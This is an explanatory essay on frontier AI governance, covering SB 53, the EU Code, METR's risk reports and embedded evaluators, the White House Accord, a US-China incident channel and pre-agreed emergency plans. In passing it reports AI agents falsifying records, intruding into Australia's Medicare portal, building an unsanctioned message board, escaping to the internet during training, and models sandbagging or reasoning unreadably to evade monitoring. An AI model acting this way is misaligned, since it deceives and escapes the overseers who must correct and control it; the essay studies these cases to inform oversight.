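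The EU asks for more. According to the AI Futures blog, companies that follow the Code must study four dangers in detail: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must have qualified outsiders test each frontier model before release. The tests must check for scheming, such as a model deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. The EU's AI Office then gets the test results, a description of the company's security and a forecast of when its models will reach the next level of risk.

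For much of this work, the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods instead of a fixed standard. When one company improves its tests, the EU can demand the same from the others. The rule works less well if no company wants to be the first to improve, since the state of the art may then be poor.

The Code's main weakness is that the reports depend on companies offering their models in Europe. The AI Futures blog predicts that companies close to AGI will release fewer models there and worry less about fines, so the AI Office might stop hearing from them just when the danger is greatest. Earlier reporting could still help, because officials in an emergency could ask for existing documents and companies would have safety staff who knew how to work with outside experts.

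SB 53 goes further by covering companies' internal use of their models. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model in internal use will get around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require death, injury or a catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach might qualify, since some of the agents' records were false, but OpenAI could dispute whether it showed a materially greater risk. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal probably would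 not qualify, because it injured nobody and the agent got past the portal's controls, not OpenAI's.

When the duty does apply, the developer reports to a state office, not to the owner of the damaged system. SB 53 would therefore not have corrected OpenAI's most obvious mistake in the Medicare case, its delay in warning Australia. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that California still needs, among other things, better information on serious incidents.

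### Promises that companies write themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but it sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Singer and colleagues defend this approach on the grounds that early rules can be bad. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write better laws.

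In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had treated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable of cyberattacks, and the group said the company had released it without the protections against misalignment that its framework promised for such models. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the wording of its own framework was ambiguous, and that it had intended those protections only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

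A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic already had a voluntary safety policy when SB 53 passed, and wrote a separate compliance framework for the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigned for SB 53, that this framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of Anthropic with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including its support for SB 53 and the delay in releasing Mythos.

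In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes more generally from the two documents that a company can write one version for the law and another that it actually uses. He finds the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI very informative, but doubts that anyone could define the required contents tightly enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming the rules. Regulators can still rule out the vaguest frameworks. Singer and colleagues say the level of detail is one of the first choices California has to make.

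Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies comply with the rest of the law, because the incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies franker with the state, but the public then depends on a small office to notice when a report is missing.

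### Employees who report problems

Staff can often see that a company isn't following its framework long before a regulator can. In 2024, Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he stood to lose valuable shares. OpenAI stopped threatening to take back shares after journalists revealed these agreements. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks.

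SB 53 grants part of what they wanted. It bars developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

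But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found agents using an improvised message board while repairing a server might not qualify. SB 53 also does not protect people who talk to journalists. Such conversations are how the public learned in November 2026 about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. There is a reasonable case for sending trade secrets to an official before a newspaper, but it is much weaker if the official has nobody who can tell whether the warning is serious.

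### How METR made its Frontier Risk Report

Outside examiners can supply some of the expertise that regulators lack. On 19 May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on the danger of losing control of AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how she and her colleagues at METR produced it:

1. METR worked out the structure of the argument it wanted to make about risk.
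2. It wrote a questionnaire to collect the facts that the argument needed. Each question had to have an obvious connection to misalignment.
3. METR's contacts at each company sent draft answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff went over them. METR then received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response".
4. The companies decided what to redact. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence.
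5. Once the companies had finished, METR could talk to a wider range of experts, who raised many points that the small group had not considered.

One question was whether any model reasoned in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read, instead of in English. This matters because companies monitor their models partly by reading their written reasoning. All four companies said they did not use such designs. The answer is reassuring if true, but METR could not check it through the questionnaire.

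Cotra's main complaint is that METR could ask only about dangers it had already thought of. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, because the link to misalignment was not obvious enough. In April, while METR was preparing the report, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks and was finding that many of the tasks were flawed. An open question about training could have led METR to the problem, though Anthropic might have redacted the answer.

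Similarly, nobody would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents had built themselves a message board. An OpenAI team first noticed the board in late May, after METR had published. A questionnaire can show whether companies have dealt with known risks, but examiners need to investigate for themselves to find new ones.

### What redaction hides

METR had much closer access to the evidence when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted information. The published assessment includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

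These terms are a real improvement on the questionnaire, because readers at least know where material was removed, though they still cannot tell what it said. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another group of experts might so have reached a different conclusion from the same data. thezvi points out that Anthropic even redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that could stop AI research from accelerating further.

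Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought giving competitors "a roadmap" for going faster would be worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason to hide the methods that produced the speed-up, but not to blur its size, since knowing the size doesn't tell competitors how to achieve it.

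Yet Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, was less clear about the size of the speed-up from AI. The public version described it as large but less than double. METR also saw a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

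The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, reading her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy, went further and thought the company had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

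Requiring companies to publish every internal risk report might not solve this problem, because staff who expect the public to read a document will write more cautiously and may leave out the doubts that would be most useful to a safety team. Staff can be more candid if an examiner reads the private version and reports any misleading difference from the public one. This worked here because METR could publish its disagreement.

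### Evaluators who work inside a company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. McCandlish said METR's study of the speed-up was separate from this commitment and had begun well before it.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. An evaluator who hears about a strange result in conversation can follow it up without first justifying the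 question, which Cotra could not do in the spring.

The company is developing three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of the August risk report on these terms.
- At the second level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact some information, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
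- The third level adds access like an employee's. Only METR has it so far.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It hopes evaluators can learn almost as much as its own staff and then give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices.

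But METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. Whether a model thinks in neuralese is a question about its architecture, so even embedded evaluators may be unable to confirm the answer that Anthropic gave METR in the spring. The blogger thezvi thinks companies are doing something useful but not providing the employee-like access they promised, because protecting their intellectual property makes that access expensive and annoying to provide.

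The work is also very large for six people, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He objects to Anthropic's comparison with the government examiners who work inside large banks. Banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. The agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At 30 seconds per message, six people working eight hours a day would need about 12 days to read the messages from that one incident. Evaluators will have to use AI to search the records, which creates a problem if the AI is a version of the model under investigation.

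Evaluators' independence also depends on who chooses them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. It still needs a company's permission to enter, and a company that disliked a harsh report could invite a more lenient evaluator next time. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

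An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how serious this can be. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign some auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. The auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

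Governments could copy the main feature of the Gujarat reform by assigning evaluators to AI companies and funding them through a charge on the whole industry. AI evaluators care about their reputations, and METR's November reports show that it will contradict a company that gives it access, but the reform did not depend on finding unusually honest auditors. Rechecking evaluators' work would be harder than rechecking smoke measurements, because alignment is much harder to measure.

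Without such a law, evaluators can at least agree on minimum terms. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. If several respected groups insisted on these terms, a company would find it harder to choose a less demanding evaluator.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page agreement is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and it has four layers:

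- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or getting into systems without permission;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has faults repaired;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

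Some of these layers address weaknesses that the summer's incidents exposed. At OpenAI, the people who repaired the service that the agents had knocked out did not know what another team had seen. A board committee that received every serious report would have been more likely to connect the outage with the other team's sighting, if somebody had recognised that first sighting as serious.

The third layer is much looser. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify how to test a model, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. One company could satisfy the accord by giving six METR researchers an office, and another by paying a consultant to read its policies. Each company's auditor reports to its board, so the people in a position to act are directors, who also have a duty to shareholders.

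Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with a June executive order, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm thought the White House had since moved towards a lighter approach, which Trump described as self-policing. In October, he created an interagency group to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI.

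### Disclosure or binding tests

In June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency laws, which Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois, had been the right first step but were no longer enough. He believed Mythos had removed the doubt about what form the dangers would take, at least for cyberattacks.

Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a dangerous model's release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government licensed and inspected. To guard against political favouritism, he wanted to limit the blocking power to those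 four risks.

The proposal addresses a weakness in SB 53. A company can disclose that its model is dangerous, fully comply with its own framework and still release the model. California may then know exactly what is wrong but have no power under SB 53 to stop the release. However, the Gujarat experiment suggests that licensing private testers would not be enough to make them independent if developers still chose and paid them.

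Blocking a release would also do little about a model that the company kept for its own research. By November, Amodei wanted risk assessments before training and internal deployment too, as part of wider proposals for pacing.

Some of his critics distrust his motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using fear as marketing. Rich companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than new ones can. A high computing threshold reduces that problem, because a company that can pay to train a frontier model can usually pay to have it tested. Anthropic's motives also don't show whether the tests would work.

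A draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin argued that it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model, and thezvi judged it not clearly better than passing nothing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote in his November essay that any federal law should primarily be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. That position is better than the leaked draft's, and lawmakers can hold him to it.

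Other critics find even binding tests too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar responds to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". The blogger thezvi supports testing but notes that the main developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, and that a test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Someone has to decide in advance which result would block a model. Nobody has a reliable test for a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested, so the power to block models would work better against one that openly helps with cyberattacks than against one that schemes.

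### Total research transparency

Cotra's preferred solution, total research transparency, would eliminate most of the bargaining over access. Outsiders could see almost everything that an AI company's researchers see, including training code, model designs and the curves that predict how performance will improve with more computing power. They could also run any experiment that the researchers could run. The model weights would stay inaccessible, even to the company's own researchers, as would customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

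The idea comes from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement to regulate frontier AI jointly. It goes far beyond Kokotajlo's essay on secret training, in which he asked for openness about capabilities and safety cases and for vetted researchers to have monitored access to models.

Cotra expects two large benefits. Scientists could get information without first explaining why they needed it, and could discuss what they found with anyone from the first day. They would be much more likely to notice dangers that no questionnaire had mentioned, and to agree on which ways of building AI are safe. Enforcement would also be simpler. If experts agreed that developers should never train models to think in neuralese, for instance, anyone could look at the designs and see who was doing it. Lawmakers would not need to foresee every loophole, because researchers at rival companies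 would have the knowledge and the motive to expose a company that broke the spirit of a rule.

A company would also find it much harder to build a secret loyalty into its models, so that a system running part of a government served the company's leaders. An auditor who sees only a model's answers could easily miss such a loyalty, but one who can inspect the training code and data might find it.

Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets. Investors might then put less money into research, as Bostrom expected of any general rule requiring openness. The United States would also lose much of its lead over China. In the earlier example from the 2013 race model, a merged American project eight months ahead of China faced a 33% chance of disaster. If half of that lead came from secret methods, sharing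 them would cut the lead to four months and raise the chance of disaster to 67%.

That calculation assumes the two countries keep racing. If they have agreed to slow down, sharing research helps each see that the other is keeping to the agreement, and the lead matters less. Total research transparency therefore makes much more sense as part of such an agreement than when one country does it alone.

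Even if the weights were locked up, a person who could run any experiment on a model could retrain it to help with a biological weapon. Somebody would have to screen experiments for misuse and decide who gets computing time, since large experiments are expensive. Outsiders would also still need to search for hidden data centres, because they could not inspect a second project that a government or company had concealed.

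Cotra expects that the world will probably have to settle for less than total research transparency and rely on a system of outside auditors, for which she regards METR's work as a prototype. She thinks such a system could achieve a great deal, especially with more embedded assessments. But she warns that without total transparency, it would be harder to know whether people can trust AI systems that may soon have tremendous power over them.

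## Measures that leave rivals better off too

AI companies would resist total research transparency, but they may willingly accept win-win measures, which are precautions that leave every party better off by its own standards. Such measures are possible because a disaster at one developer can hurt the others, so each has some interest in its rivals' safety.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster at either of two laboratories would make each of them lose 10. Laboratory B has a 20% chance of causing one, and Laboratory A has a safety technique that would cut this to 10%. If A shares the technique, its expected loss from a disaster at B falls from 2 to 1, but B may also catch up a little. A should share if it would lose 0.5 from its reduced lead, but not if it would lose 1.5.

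B gains in both cases, because it also saves 1 and takes over whatever lead A loses. The two laboratories together would therefore be better off if A shared, even when A alone would be worse off. B could compensate A with a payment or a technique of its own. The last row of the table supposes that A also has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, that B's technique would cut this to 10%, and that the effects on the lead cancel out.

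| Arrangement | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| A shares, and the lost lead is worth 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| A shares, and the lost lead is worth 1.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| The same, but B pays A 1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| A and B swap techniques | +2 | +2 |

A's decision depends on what its leaders believe. If they think a disaster would mean a loss of only 4, sharing is worth 0.4 to them, and they will refuse to share even when the lead they would lose is worth only 0.5. Governments may also care about being ahead for its own sake. If A counted half of B's total gain as a loss to itself, A's total in the first row would be −0.25, and the measure would no longer be win-win.

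### Safety research that rivals can share

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental explosion could have started a war that neither side wanted, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this precedent and others to consider which AI safety research rivals could do together.

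They warn that joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up with another, expose national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in shared software. They conclude that verification methods and written protocols are easier to work on together than shared infrastructure and model tests.

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. A better way to check that figure does little to help anyone train a more powerful model. Rivals can also agree in advance to limit what an inspector sees. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a country that helped design the checking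 tools could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

Protocols put existing knowledge into a form that all parties accept, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. Agreeing on them reveals little, because the parties can keep to what they all already know. The main risk is political, since governments and companies sometimes push for standards that favour themselves.

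Infrastructure is harder to share safely. A partner that receives computing power for safety experiments could also use it to train a dangerous model. Testing models together can be even more sensitive. Testers need to know a good deal about biological weapons to find out whether a model could help someone build one, and neither government will want to share that knowledge with the other.

Even safety research that reveals no secrets can speed up the race, because safety techniques can make AI more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. It made language models better behaved and much easier to sell. In the payoff example, B might respond to A's technique by running a more powerful model, so that B's risk fell only from 20% to 16%. A would then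 save 0.4, less than the 0.5 it lost by sharing.

The objection is strong for techniques that make models follow instructions better, because developers want those anyway, but it is weak for many of the precautions that companies neglected in 2026. For example, reminding developers to check that a test environment has no internet connection does not make their models more capable.

The United States and China both gain from shared safety research, but the leader usually risks more because it has more secrets to lose. Scientists have cooperated more than governments have. Since 2017, Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety, though most such papers have no foreign authors. Experts from both countries also contributed to the international scientific report on advanced AI, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. The two governments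 held talks on AI in Geneva that month, and in November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Two years later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Comparing methods is safer than testing models together, provided officials leave out the details of weapons tests.

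### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An incident channel lets one government quickly warn another that an AI system has done something dangerous. Suppose an AI agent from one country accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers in another. To use invented numbers again, there might be a 5% chance that the second government takes this for an attack and starts a conflict that does 100 units of harm to each side. If a prompt warning cuts the chance to 2%, it reduces each side's expected harm by 3 units. The country that sends the warning has to admit a fault and may reveal something about its models, but it should still send the warning if it values those drawbacks at less than 3 units.

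On 20 September 2026, the United States proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. American officials made the proposal in New York to a team led by the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel when they met in Washington later that week.

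*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' accounts side by side, and they are nearly the same. Both announce a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue and said "in November".

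CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement over a name matters little by itself, but the channel will need a shared definition of an incident, which will be harder to leave vague.

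EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither side had explained in public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare intrusion would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

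Triolo also points out that each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The United States has only part of one, mainly California's law. A hotline between governments is no use while a company keeps an incident secret, as OpenAI did for weeks after the Medicare intrusion.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the promised November exchange to mean this meeting. Afterwards, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major military actions", which would be a much narrower promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on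 human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, gives a more general account, in which Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

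Rivalry over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military use. He may be right, since a country can want to get ahead of a rival and still want to avoid an accidental war.

A greater danger is that one side will close the channel when relations are worst and a warning would be most valuable. In August 2022, China suspended a hotline with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. American and Chinese defence officials met in early November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. The two countries could make the AI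 channel more durable by having technical staff handle its routine work, so that contact could continue if political talks stopped.

### Defences that help whatever happens with AI

Some defences don't depend on a rival's cooperation. A new virus would spread across borders whether a terrorist made it with AI's help or it came from a bat, so a country that stops an outbreak protects its rivals too.

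Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous germ. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which began in 2009 and includes the Chinese company BGI, have agreed to screen both orders and customers. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, but someone with bad intentions needs to find only one firm that doesn't screen. Everyone gains from the screening, but the companies that do it pay for the staff and may lose impatient customers to firms that don't. They therefore have a commercial interest in a law that binds every firm.

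*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA synthesis. Researchers from the United States, China and Europe built it together and tested it on 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) made by companies in all three places. It is a good example of rivals sharing a defence that gives none of them an advantage.

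Nucleic acid screening has to keep up with AI. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that existing screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix. The improved tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work, but the 3% they missed is a reason to have other defences too.

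Early detection is one of these measures. The waste-water monitoring that Todd favours would sequence all the genetic material and flag anything growing exponentially. The existing American programme mostly looks for known germs. It cost about $125 million a year in 2025, when the White House proposed cutting it to about $25 million. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad had a 1% chance of starting each year, its expected cost would be $160 billion a year. A programme costing $125 million a year would pay for itself by reducing that cost by less than 0.1%. Sequencing everything would cost more, but even at ten times the price it would need to reduce the expected cost by only about 0.8% to break even.

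Detection helps only if people can then slow the spread. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that protective equipment, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lights each independently prevent 40% of infections. Each infected person would then infect 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.65 others, and the outbreak would shrink.

Even measures that benefit most countries can leave some worse off. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa. The world benefited from the warning, but the bans hurt South Africa. Governments could reduce this penalty by promising in advance to compensate countries that report early. Fear of a similar penalty could discourage a country from using an AI incident channel.

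Repairing software flaws has similar benefits and drawbacks. According to Todd, Anthropic's Mythos found a flaw that human reviewers had missed for 27 years. In August 2025, DARPA, an American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws. The entrants found 86% and repaired 68% of the flaws the organisers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. Several teams then released their systems for anyone to use, including people in China.

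Fixing software flaws benefits most users, but intelligence agencies that secretly use a flaw lose access once it is fixed. Publishing a fix can also temporarily endanger users who are slow to update, as the GLM-5.3 experiment with Firefox showed. Repairs therefore come closest to benefiting everyone when hospitals and small firms get updates quickly. Governments could pay for these updates, which many of those organisations are slow to install.

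### Sharing the benefits

Defences reduce what rivals could lose. Another approach is to reduce what they gain by coming first. Suppose the winner of a race gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. A company that can raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points by skipping safety work gains 10 on average. If the winner gets 80 and the loser 20, the same shortcut gains it only 6.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. That is now over $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has earned. The promise costs a company very little today because it will probably never have to keep it. If it does, the money will come from its shareholders and benefit people around the world.

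The clause would probably do more for fairness than for safety. If the winner gained 100 and gave 20 of it to charities, while its rival got nothing, the difference between winning and losing would fall only from 100 to 80. A rival that hadn't signed would still be racing for the full 100. The effect on governments could be larger, because their citizens would receive some of the money even if a foreign company won.

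A promise to share a fortune that nobody has made yet is also hard to believe. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It abandoned the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, leaving the non-profit with a stake of about 26%. That stake could still be worth a great deal, but a rival that had slowed down because it trusted the original cap would have made a mistake.

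Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes giving rivals a stake in AGI before the race to develop it ends. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies. Voting rights could depend partly on whether a shareholder's country had agreed to rules for responsible AI.

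The first example shows how ownership could change a rival's choices. When the lost lead was worth 1.5, sharing the technique left A 0.5 worse off and B 2.5 better off. If A owned 20% of B, it would receive 0.5 from B's gain and break even. With a slightly larger stake, it would have a selfish reason to share the technique.

Bostrom writes that this degree of shareholding is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own AI projects at present, though it might make those projects a little less urgent. It could matter more if everyone recognised that racing was extremely dangerous. But dividends would do little to compensate a country that fears military defeat, and the host government could still refuse to sell it the most powerful AI.

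Bostrom's proposal has losers too. In one version, governments would subsidise a single company and obstruct its competitors. People without savings could not buy shares, although their governments or charities could buy some for them. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. A project owned by the American government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he estimates about 0.96 for such a project and 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

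In June 2025, Bostrom thought the existing arrangement already roughly matched his model, since anyone could buy shares in Google's parent company or Meta, though a few people controlled both companies. However, governments restrict this kind of ownership between the United States and China. American officials can block Chinese stakes in American companies, and since January 2025 American rules have banned some private investments in Chinese AI.

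Todd favours a treaty in which countries share the benefits of AI and agree not to rush ahead of one another. He fears that without one, a country that expected to be left behind for good might start a war. Shares in the company could make such a treaty more believable, because each country would own something before it had to slow down. But governments can seize shares. In 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, and China has reason to expect similar treatment in a conflict. Bostrom suggests spreading the company's data centres across several countries, so that a cheated partner could seize those on its own soil. That would make the promise to share more credible, but it would mean guarding the model weights in more places.

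## Plans agreed in advance for emergencies and for slowing down

Treaties and shareholdings take years to change what rivals want, but the staff on duty may have only minutes to respond if an AI agent escapes from a test. They will do better if somebody has already decided what to do.

### The five parts of a plan

A plan starts with a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that sets off an agreed response. It also needs someone to watch for the trigger, someone with the authority to act, a rehearsed response, and a condition for resuming normal work. The table applies these parts to the incident of 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised internet access during training.

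| Part | What the planner has to settle | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which observation starts the response | Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes |
| Watcher | Who looks for it, at any hour | A person on call acknowledged the alert three minutes later |
| Authority | Who may act without asking permission | An automatic system was supposed to stop the run, and engineers could also stop it |
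| Rehearsed response | What they do, and whether it works | The automatic shutdown failed, and engineers stopped the run by hand after another two and a half hours |
| Condition for resuming | What has to be true before work restarts | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and did so on 1 October |

OpenAI's condition for resuming was vague. A company that loses money every day it pauses may be quick to decide that it is confident enough to resume. OpenAI could have promised to restart only after the shutdown procedure had stopped a live run within five minutes in three drills, with an outsider watching.

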